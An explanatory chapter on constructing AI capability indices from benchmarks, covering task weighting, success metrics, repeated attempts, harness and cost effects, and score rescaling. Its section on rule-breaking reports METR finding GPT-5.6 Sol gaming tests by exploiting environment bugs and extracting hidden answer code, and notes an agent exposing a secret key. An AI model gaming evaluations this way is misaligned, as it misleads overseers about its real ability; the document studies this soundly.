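OpenAI built its benchmark GDPval around a frame of sectors and occupations from the start (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it chose the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o labelled each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. The final list has 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

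Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. The headline results use a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Other professionals compare the model's work on these tasks with a human expert's, without being told which is which.

Wages helped determine which occupations entered the benchmark but don't affect their weights. Each occupation has five tasks and therefore a weight of 1/44, or about 2.3%, however many people work in it. The professionals chose which tasks to write, so the tasks within an occupation are not a random sample, although the professionals matched them to O*NET to spread the coverage.

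GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that the physical tasks robots can already perform, mostly in limited settings, take up 34% of US working hours, so excluding manual work alone leaves out at least a third of working time. The 60% rule also excludes the digital tasks in any occupation that is only half digital.

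At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the graders judged at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 the top score had reached 74%, with GPT-5.2 Pro winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, drew its tasks from the freelance market. Its team started with the 64 categories of work on the platform Upwork and removed 21 that they could not test in a standard way, such as local photography, which is physical, and search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. For each of the other 43, they advertised for freelancers willing to sell a past project, including the client's brief, the input files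 and the finished work. They paid an average of $41 per project.

After cleaning, the researchers had 240 projects in 23 categories. They had lost nearly as many categories while collecting and checking the work as they had excluded by rule. About one project in six came from outside this procedure, mostly from digital work they found online. The benchmark also excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires contact with a client or a team.

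Most of the projects are work that someone paid for, which Brand and Burnham consider an advantage over tasks that experts devise. But freelancers chose which projects to offer, so the projects are not a random sample. Mazeika and colleagues report that the average completion time of 28.9 hours matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs, which suggests that the projects are typical in length. The mix of work is less likely to be typical. Brand and Burnham point out that the benchmark is skewed towards multimedia because human judges have to assess the results by eye or ear.

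The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The best system at launch, an AI agent called Manus, reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher rates for newer models: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase may come from the test conditions. The newer models worked in a stronger harness, in which a second AI agent criticised each draft, and had $50 or $150 to spend per project. The limit in the original tests was $30, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

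In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable digital work, and both count a tie with a professional as a success. Brand and Burnham attribute the gap to the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index and to the models' weakness with images, sound and video. The Center for AI Safety's later results support the second explanation, because the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Brand and Burnham warn against generalising from either score to all valuable computer work, because remote work and the wider economy include far more than the two benchmarks cover.

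### How weights reverse a ranking

Even with a fixed battery, the weights can determine which system comes first. In the two-system example, A led B by 0.600 to 0.575 when every family had a weight of 0.25. Suppose the publisher decides that office documents are half of the work that matters and changes the weights as follows.

| Task family | A's score minus B's | Equal weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
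| Coding | +0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Maths | +0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Office documents | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Visual puzzles | −0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| **Index of A** | | **0.600** | **0.55** |
| **Index of B** | | **0.575** | **0.58** |

For A, the new sum is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.55. For B, it is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58. B now leads by 0.03, although both systems have the same task scores as before.

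The difference between two indices is the weighted sum of the differences within each family:

$$\hat{I}(A) - \hat{I}(B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\big(\bar{x}_k(A) - \bar{x}_k(B)\big)$$

A reader can use this to work out how far the weights must move before the order changes. If office documents have weight *w* and the other three families share the rest equally, A's lead is 0.067 − 0.167*w*, which reaches zero at *w* = 0.40. If one system were at least as good as the other in every family, no choice of weights could put it behind. Reporting the family scores therefore lets readers check whether a ranking depends on the weights.

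Weighting also changed the order of two models in the first results of the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues reported both the automation rate, which counts every project equally, and the dollars earned, which weights each project by its price. Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858 in total, and GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180, so Grok 4 ranked higher on automation rate and GPT-5 on dollars earned. With so few successes, neither order is good evidence about which model is better.

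### Who should set the weights

Weighting tasks by frequency of use is natural for an index meant to predict an ordinary user's experience. Miller and Tang used data on more than four million requests to Claude, which Anthropic had matched to occupational tasks. The 100 most common of 35,014 tasks accounted for just over half of all use, so an index with these weights would get half its value from 0.3% of the tasks. However, people tend to stop asking AI for things it does badly, so weights taken from usage records will favour the models' existing strengths. Weights based on human working hours, which Anthropic uses in its study of robots, avoid this problem because they include work that nobody gives to an AI.

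An economist may prefer to weight tasks by their monetary value. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the value of each GDPval task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage, and Mazeika and colleagues use the price of each project in the Remote Labor Index. Money gives different kinds of work a common unit, but unpaid work gets no weight, and a few expensive tasks can dominate the index. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 and the most expensive cost over $10,000. A $10,000 project counts as much as 50 median ones and makes up about 7% of the benchmark's total value of $143,991.

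Neither basis suits a hospital that worries about rare but dangerous errors. Suppose 1% of its requests concern drug doses, and a mistake there does 100 times as much damage as any other mistake. Weighting tasks by frequency times damage gives 0.01 × 100 = 1 for doses and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for everything else, so doses receive slightly more than half of the weight. But estimates of damage are usually much less certain than counts of requests, and in an average, good results on harmless tasks can still make up for dangerous failures. A separate minimum score for the dangerous tasks would often serve the hospital better.

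Expert judgement is the only option for work too new to have usage records or prices. Every other method also requires some judgement, since someone has to choose the usage log or estimate the damage. Outsiders can't recalculate a judgement as they can a count. A publisher can partly make up for this by asking several experts to set weights independently and reporting the index under each set. If the ranking is the same under every set, the experts' disagreement does not affect that comparison.

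The right basis for the weights depends on the claim. A publisher should fix the weights before seeing the scores, because anyone who knew the results of A and B could choose the winner by setting the weight of office documents above or below 0.40.

### An audit of MMLU

Weights matter only to the extent that the task families rank systems differently. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used test of language models, is a good place to look for such differences. It has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and its total score is the share of correct answers. The 19 subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) are a third of the subjects but have 22% of the questions, so they receive 22% of the weight.

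Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed about 14 million answers from 1,000 open-weight models. They used item response theory, which infers each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A version that gave each AI model separate abilities for STEM and for all other subjects predicted answers the researchers had held back better than a version with a single ability.

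The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, so they are distinguishable but nearly the same. Either one accounts for about 93% of the variance in the other. Part of this agreement probably comes from the wide range of model sizes, from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, since size also strengthened the general factor in Kearns's analysis. The sample is also less varied than its 869 distinct models suggest, because they come from only 50 combinations of model family and size.

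Paquin and Jain then tested whether the same features make a question difficult in both groups. They measured nine features of the wording, such as the length of the reasoning chain and the rarity of the words, which together explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty across the whole test. STEM questions were harder when they named more people, places and other entities, but other questions were not. Of the nine differences between the groups, only this one passed the strictest statistical test, and a joint test of all nine was borderline.

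Paquin and Jain also tested how well the total works for choosing models. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 46 were also in the top 50 for non-STEM questions, but only 39 were in the top 50 for STEM, so 22% of the choices were wrong for a STEM application. STEM is not special in this respect. When the comparison used random sets of questions of the same size instead of STEM, 14% of the choices were wrong, and when it used comparable groups of whole subjects chosen at random, 22% were. Relying on the total is still a disadvantage for a buyer who needs STEM skills, but, as the paper acknowledges, the result is not evidence of two separate abilities.

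This evidence does not fully support the paper's broader conclusion that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts rather than reasoning, because the split between STEM and other subjects only roughly matches the split between reasoning and recall. College biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, while formal logic is grouped with the other subjects but requires reasoning.

The total is a fair summary for most of the models, since the two abilities, each on a standardised scale, were within about a quarter of a standard deviation of each other in 83.5% of cases. But some models tuned for reasoning were much stronger in STEM. For Qwen2-72B, one of these, the gap was 0.88 standard deviations. Raising the weight of STEM from 22% to a third, so that every subject counted equally, would probably change the overall order very little, but it could decide a close comparison between one of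 these models and another that is better at everything else.

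## Deciding what counts as success, and at what cost

An answer to an MMLU question is right or wrong, so anyone with the answer key can score it. Scoring longer tasks requires more decisions. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. It may file an expense claim with one wrong receipt, succeed only on its third try, or reach the right result by a forbidden method. The success metric has to give each of these outcomes a score. The score also depends on how much the agent could spend and which harness it ran in.

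### Full completion or partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduces a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent submits a reimbursement claim using evidence from emails, a bank's website and an earlier report. The evaluators check the final state of each task against a list of checkpoints, 27 on average, which gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. They then average the scores over the *N* tasks in two ways, for which *RSIAgent* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formulas:

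$$\text{Partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_i = 1]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that meets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints therefore adds 0.96 to the first sum and nothing to the second.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial-credit score of 54.8% in the same runs. The choice of metric can also change how two models rank. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The difference in completed tasks is only about six tasks, so neither result shows which model is better.

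The two metrics differ so much because an agent completes a task only if it meets every checkpoint. If a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, its partial score averages 95%, but it completes the task only 25% of the time (0.95²⁷). Raising the chance to 98% adds three points to the average partial score and more than doubles the completion rate, to 58%. The gap is usually smaller in practice because real checkpoints are not independent, and one early mistake can make the agent miss several.

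Partial credit is a suitable metric when a person will finish the work anyway, and it shows progress on tasks that no system completes yet. Full completion is the better metric when unfinished work has no value, as with a payment sent to the wrong account.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, reports an OSWorld 2.0 score of 72.6%, which is not comparable with the 20.6% of Claude Opus 4.8. Unlike the 20.6%, Astra's score includes partial credit, and it covers only the 82 tasks that work offline, in a version of the benchmark from August 2026. Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8% is not comparable either, because it covers all 108 tasks in the June version. With the same tasks and scoring as Astra, OpenAI lists 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5.

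An index also needs a rule for scoring tasks that have no valid result. *RSIAgent* reports that one of the 82 offline tasks failed during set-up and counts it as zero. This can lower a score by up to 1.2 points.

Some evaluators choose a pass mark below full credit. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, counts a score of 0.75 as a pass and ranks models by the share of tasks they pass on all three attempts. Its developers recalculated the ranking with other pass marks and compared each result with the original by Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models. The correlation was 0.93 for a pass mark of 0.80 and 0.74 for 0.90. Leaving ties aside, about 3.5% of the pairs changed order in the first case and 13% in the second. The exact pass mark therefore has little effect on this ranking as long as it stays close to 0.75.

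### Programs, people and models as graders

Grading by program is cheap and consistent, but a program checks only what its author thought of. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the program checks only the places along the route, an agent can get credit for a driving route. Programs can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in coding benchmarks often come from real software projects, where developers wrote them to validate one particular change, so they may reject a correct solution that works differently.

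In March, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, compared automated tests with human judgement. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in open-source software. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who had written them. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of these did not fix the fault, while others worked but fell short of the project's code standards.

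The maintainers were not a perfect standard either. METR also showed them 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. This adjustment reduced the maintainers' shortfall from the automated scores from 35 percentage points to about 24. Both gaps are large, but the study covers older models, the newest from 2025, and gave each a single attempt without the feedback that human developers normally get.

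A language model can judge things that no program can check, such as whether an email suits the occasion. *OSWorld 2.0* limits such grading to 11.53% of the total score and half of any one task's score. The graders answer yes-or-no questions from a checklist, and the team first tested each grading prompt on correct results and similar wrong ones.

The specification should name the grading model, because other researchers may use a different one. The official OSWorld 2.0 results use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses qwen3.7-plus as both agent and grader. A model that misreads a chart while working might accept the same misreading while grading. The agent in that paper could also type commands, whereas most of the official agents worked only through the screen, so the grader is not the only difference between its results and the official ones.

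### One attempt or several

Suppose two more invented systems, C and D, each solve 50% of the tasks on average. C solves the same half every time. D has an independent 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If each system attempts every task five times, the results are as follows.

| Measure | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on a single attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 50% | 96.9% |
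| Five successes in five attempts | 50% | 3.1% |

D has a 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, chance of failing all five attempts at a task, so it succeeds at least once on 96.9% of tasks. Its chance of succeeding on all five attempts is also 3.1%. Further attempts don't change C's results.

Researchers call the second measure pass@*k* and the third pass^*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If *p* is the probability that the system solves task *t* in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

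$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[1-(1-p_t)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[p_t^{\,k}\big]$$

The power has to be applied before averaging. Putting the average of 50% into these formulas gives the right figures for D but the wrong ones for C.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@*k* when a person can pick the best of several outputs, and pass^*k* for agents that work unattended. A programmer who can test five drafts and keep the one that works should prefer D. A company whose agent issues refunds without supervision should prefer C, provided it knows which refunds C handles correctly. The single-attempt average suits a service where each customer asks once and the company wants to know how many will get a correct answer.

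C's advantage depends on the same tasks being repeated. If the company gives each system five different tasks drawn at random from a large pool, both have the same 3.1% chance of solving all five. C becomes more useful only once the company learns which half of the tasks to give it. Pass@*k* also assumes that someone can recognise the correct output. If no one can, D's 96.9% is of little use.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a separate measure of consistency, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, with *p* estimated from repeated runs. It is 1 for C. For D it approaches 0 as the number of runs grows, but with five runs per task it averages 0.2, because chance makes some tasks look consistent.

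Real systems fall between the two extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had AI models attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7%, close to C and D. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Its lead over Qwen3.8-27B was 15 points on the average and 37 points on the share of tasks solved all 20 times.

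Two published numbers can be enough to tell which pattern is closer. OpenAI's announcement includes results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, as with D, it would have solved 96.2% within four. It must therefore have failed repeatedly on many of the same tasks.

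Evaluators can estimate both measures from more than *k* runs. If a system succeeds in *c* of *N* attempts at a task, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives this estimate of pass@*k*, which is correct on average:

$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no success. With four successes in 20 runs, the estimate for five attempts is 71.8%. For pass^*k*, the corresponding estimate is the share of groups that contain only successes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* instead raises the observed success rate to the power *k*, which overestimates pass^*k* on average. With five runs per task, D would score about 11% instead of 3.1%.

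None of this is possible with one run per task, which cannot distinguish C from D. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers still give only the single-attempt average, and too often calculate it from a single run.

### When a system breaks the rules

Evaluators also have to decide how to score an attempt that gets the required result by cheating. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the evaluator discards the 20 attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

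The same choice had a much larger effect when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a time horizon, here the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

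| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure suits a claim about work done within limits, but it may understate the model's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have solved the task honestly. Discarding cheating attempts removes data for some tasks much more often than for others, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for this estimate. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can satisfy the scoring program by any means.

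METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. Undetected cheating counts as success under every scoring rule. A publisher should therefore state its scoring rule, how it defines and looks for cheating, and how often it found cheating.

Evaluators must also decide how to account for damage an agent does while completing a task. Li and colleagues give a task a score of 1 only if the agent passes every check, including checks that it has not changed unrelated records. *OSWorld 2.0* audits such side effects in separate safety reports. One agent, for example, copied a project to a shared server as instructed but exposed a secret access key. A separate report preserves more information, but readers who see only the main score will miss it.

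### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's puzzles, is a set of games in which the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score compares the number of actions the system needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both results on the same day in September 2026.

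The two harnesses differ in what information they carry forward. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

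| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

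The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort under the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations, the score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

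When OpenAI launched Astra, its results table listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, explains that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and admits that TNW's launch coverage had repeated the comparison without this caveat. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still an eightfold improvement, but much of the apparent jump to 99.9% came from the change of harness.

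A limit can likewise mean different things in different harnesses. *OSWorld 2.0* gave every agent in its main experiments 500 steps per task, but some agents could perform several actions in one step. With this option, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 597 actions in 161 steps, and its completion rate was 18.2%, compared with 13.9% without it. A step limit therefore fully describes the budget only if the publisher also defines a step.

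### A curve of score against cost

A single score doesn't show how much it cost to achieve. The following figures from *OSWorld 2.0* are for agents that could perform several actions per step. The last column is the cost per attempted task divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Average cost per task | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
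| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |

Claude Opus 4.8 completes the most tasks, but each completed task costs nearly twice as much as with Claude Opus 4.7. Each additional percentage point in completion rate adds about $1.60 to the cost per task when moving from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, and about $16 when moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

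To draw a curve for one system, an evaluator runs it at several settings or spending limits, chosen in advance, and plots the average score against the average amount actually spent, including the cost of failed attempts. The curve then shows the best score available for a given amount *c*:

$$S_A(c) = \max\{\text{score of } A \text{ at setting } h : \text{cost of } h \le c\}$$

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects the points for one model at different reasoning levels, and these lines usually flatten out as reasoning increases. But more reasoning doesn't always cost more. Under the Standard harness, Astra's maximum setting had both the highest score and the lowest cost, so its curve is a single step at $26,098. The maximum setting probably cost less because a model that understands a game early wastes fewer actions.

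If one system scores higher than another at every cost, it is the better choice for any budget. If their curves of score against cost cross, the ranking depends on the budget, and a publisher who wants a single index value has to choose a budget. OpenAI's table gives only each model's highest score across effort levels, so it doesn't show whether the ranking changes with the budget.

Reporting costs in dollars makes different models comparable, but prices change, so the publisher should give the date of the prices used. Time can matter as much as money. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task to score 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol takes 75 minutes to score 65.7%.

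### Best settings or identical settings

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare all models through the same minimal interface, so a company cannot improve its model's score by building a better harness. This makes differences in the results easier to attribute to the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games with this harness.

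OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use a model. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a long task, and its products work that way too. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the models under a condition that few OpenAI customers will encounter. Using identical settings for every model can therefore favor one developer's models over another's.

But results at the best settings depend on how hard someone looked for those settings, and a developer has more reason to look hard for its own model's best settings than for a rival's. The developer may also adjust the harness to the benchmark. OpenAI says its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which is plausible because it had already used them in its products.

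Buyers choosing between products are better served by comparing each system at its best settings, with the same limits on money and time. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of a change in the model itself should keep the harness fixed. Testing every system both ways serves both purposes, and a ranking that holds under both conditions is more convincing than either result alone. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with labels, and its testing policy also requires a record of the model, reasoning level and token limits (the caps on how much text it may process). A usable entry for Astra would read: high reasoning effort, Provider Adapter harness, semi-private games, 99.9%, $18,817 for the whole run.

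## Putting scores on one scale and averaging them

Astra's 99.9% is a score on one benchmark. An index has to combine it with scores that have different units and starting points, such as an Elo rating or the accuracy on a multiple-choice test, where random guessing may score 25%. After testing, the publisher has to decide how to convert the scores to a common scale and how to combine them, and either decision can change which system ranks first.

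### Five ways to rescale a score

On a multiple-choice test, part of the score usually comes from luck. Suppose a system knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance *g* of being right. Its expected score is *x* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

$$k = \frac{x-g}{1-g}$$

With four options, the chance *g* of guessing correctly is 0.25, so the correction changes 0.80 to 0.733 and 0.60 to 0.467, and a lead of 20 points grows to nearly 27. The correction assumes that a system picks at random among all four options whenever it can't identify the answer. If it can always rule out two of them, it guesses correctly half the time, and a score of 0.60 means that it can identify only 20% of the answers without guessing.

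The correction can also produce negative values. Suppose the visual puzzles in the two-system example have four options each. A's score of 0.20 then becomes −0.067 and B's 0.50 becomes 0.333, and with equal weights both systems have the same index, 0.533. If the publisher replaces negative values with 0, A leads again, by 0.550 to 0.533.

Minimum–maximum scaling can bring any unit onto a scale from 0 to 1. The publisher chooses a lower anchor *L* and an upper anchor *U*, and sets results outside them to 0 or 1:

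$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{x-L}{U-L},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Artificial Analysis's conversion of Elo ratings has this form, with anchors at 500 and 2,500. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* suggests using a strong existing system as the lower anchor and a target, such as the performance of an expert team, as the upper one. A system that scores above the upper anchor gets no extra credit. Some publishers instead use the lowest and highest scores among the tested systems as anchors, so the scale can change whenever a new system is added. If only A and B are compared, the better system in each family gets 1 and the other gets 0, so both have an index of 0.5 however large their leads are.

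Dividing a score by a reference score *R*, often a human one, gives a figure that is easy to read, such as "80% of human performance". The figure depends on which people took the test, and it makes sense only if the original scale has a true zero. On a four-option test where people score 0.90, blind guessing scores about 0.25, which would count as 28% of human performance.

A standard score, (*x* − *m*)/σ, is the distance of a score *x* from the average score *m* of a group of systems, measured in standard deviations σ. Standardizing gives every benchmark the same spread, as in factor analysis, but it can give too much influence to a saturated benchmark. If the standard deviation is 0.01 on a saturated benchmark and 0.20 on a new one, a lead of one percentage point on the first counts as much as a lead of 20 points on the second, even though many one-point leads are due to chance.

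A percentile transform replaces a score with its position in a distribution of scores. Chojecki (2025), in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, uses a version that breaks ties at random:

$$u = F(s^-) + \xi\,\big(F(s)-F(s^-)\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[0,1]$$

*F*(*s*) is the share of the distribution at or below the score *s*, and *F*(*s*⁻) is the share strictly below it. Squaring all the scores or taking their logarithms does not change the percentiles, because the scores stay in the same order. However, percentiles discard the size of the gaps between scores. If most systems score between 0.80 and 0.84, rising from 0.80 to 0.84 changes a system's percentile far more than rising from 0.20 to 0.79.

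The distribution has to come from a common reference group. If an evaluator compared each system only with its own distribution, every system would average 0.5. The transform also achieves little on pass/fail tasks. If 60% of the reference group fails a task, a pass becomes a random number between 0.6 and 1, and a fail becomes a random number between 0 and 0.6. Their averages are 0.8 and 0.3, and these differ by 0.5 whatever the failure rate. The average over many tasks therefore ranks systems as their ordinary pass rates do, with some random noise added.

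### Rescaling changes the weights

Apart from the percentile transform, all these methods subtract a constant and divide by another. When the publisher then takes a weighted average and no score hits a limit, the constants that were subtracted cancel out of the comparison between two systems:

$$\hat{I}(A)-\hat{I}(B)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{w_k}{d_k}\,\big(\bar{x}_k(A)-\bar{x}_k(B)\big)$$

Here *x̄* is the score before rescaling. The divisor *d* is 1 − *g* for the guessing correction, *U* − *L* for minimum–maximum scaling, *R* for a reference score and σ for a standard score. A benchmark family's effective weight is its published weight divided by *d*, so a family with a small divisor has more influence than its published weight suggests.

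### Means and medians

When the scores are pass rates and the weights match the task distribution, the arithmetic mean is the share of tasks the system would solve. A gain in one family offsets an equal loss in another with the same weight.

The geometric mean of *n* scores is the *n*th root of their product. For A it is (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.20)^(1/4) = 0.518, and for B it is 0.573, so B leads. The order reverses because equal percentage changes have equal effects on a geometric mean. Raising A's visual puzzle score from 0.20 to 0.22 would help it as much as raising its coding score from 0.90 to 0.99, since both are increases of 10%.

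If A solved none of its 100 visual puzzles, its index would be zero, the same as that of a system that can do nothing, because one zero makes the product zero. If it solved one, its index would be 0.245, so one lucky answer could raise the index by almost a quarter of the scale.

The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores if there is an even number of them. It is 0.65 for A and 0.60 for B. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, which gives the same values here. Both reduce the influence of a single unusual benchmark, but they can hide a serious weakness. For example, A's median would stay at 0.65 even if A failed every visual puzzle.

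The choice of rule also matters for real models. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reproduces scores on 17 benchmarks that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 3 Pro and its competitors. The following table gives an overall score for each of two competitors under five rules. The interquartile mean drops each model's four highest and four lowest scores.

| Rule | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
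|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| Median | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Interquartile mean | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| Benchmarks won | 13 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7 | 42.3 |

GPT-5.1 leads under every rule except the geometric mean, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of how well a model understands computer screens. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude scored 36.2%. Without this benchmark, GPT-5.1 would lead on the geometric mean too, by 46.2 to 42.7. Small differences near zero also have a large effect on the geometric mean. Claude's lead of 0.6 points on a very hard mathematics test, 1.6% to 1.0%, counts more than twice as much as GPT-5.1's lead of 5.6 points on a test of factual knowledge.

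### The reference problem

Dividing by a reference score creates a further problem for the arithmetic mean, which computer engineers met when comparing the speeds of machines. Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned in *How not to lie with statistics* that taking the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean.

In the two-system example, suppose one publisher divides the systems' scores by the scores of a group of people, and another divides them by the scores of an older AI model.

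| Task family | People | A ÷ people | B ÷ people | Older model | A ÷ older model | B ÷ older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Maths | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Office documents | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Visual puzzles | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | | **0.89** | **0.80** | | **0.81** | **0.90** |
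| **Geometric mean** | | **0.69** | **0.76** | | **0.78** | **0.86** |

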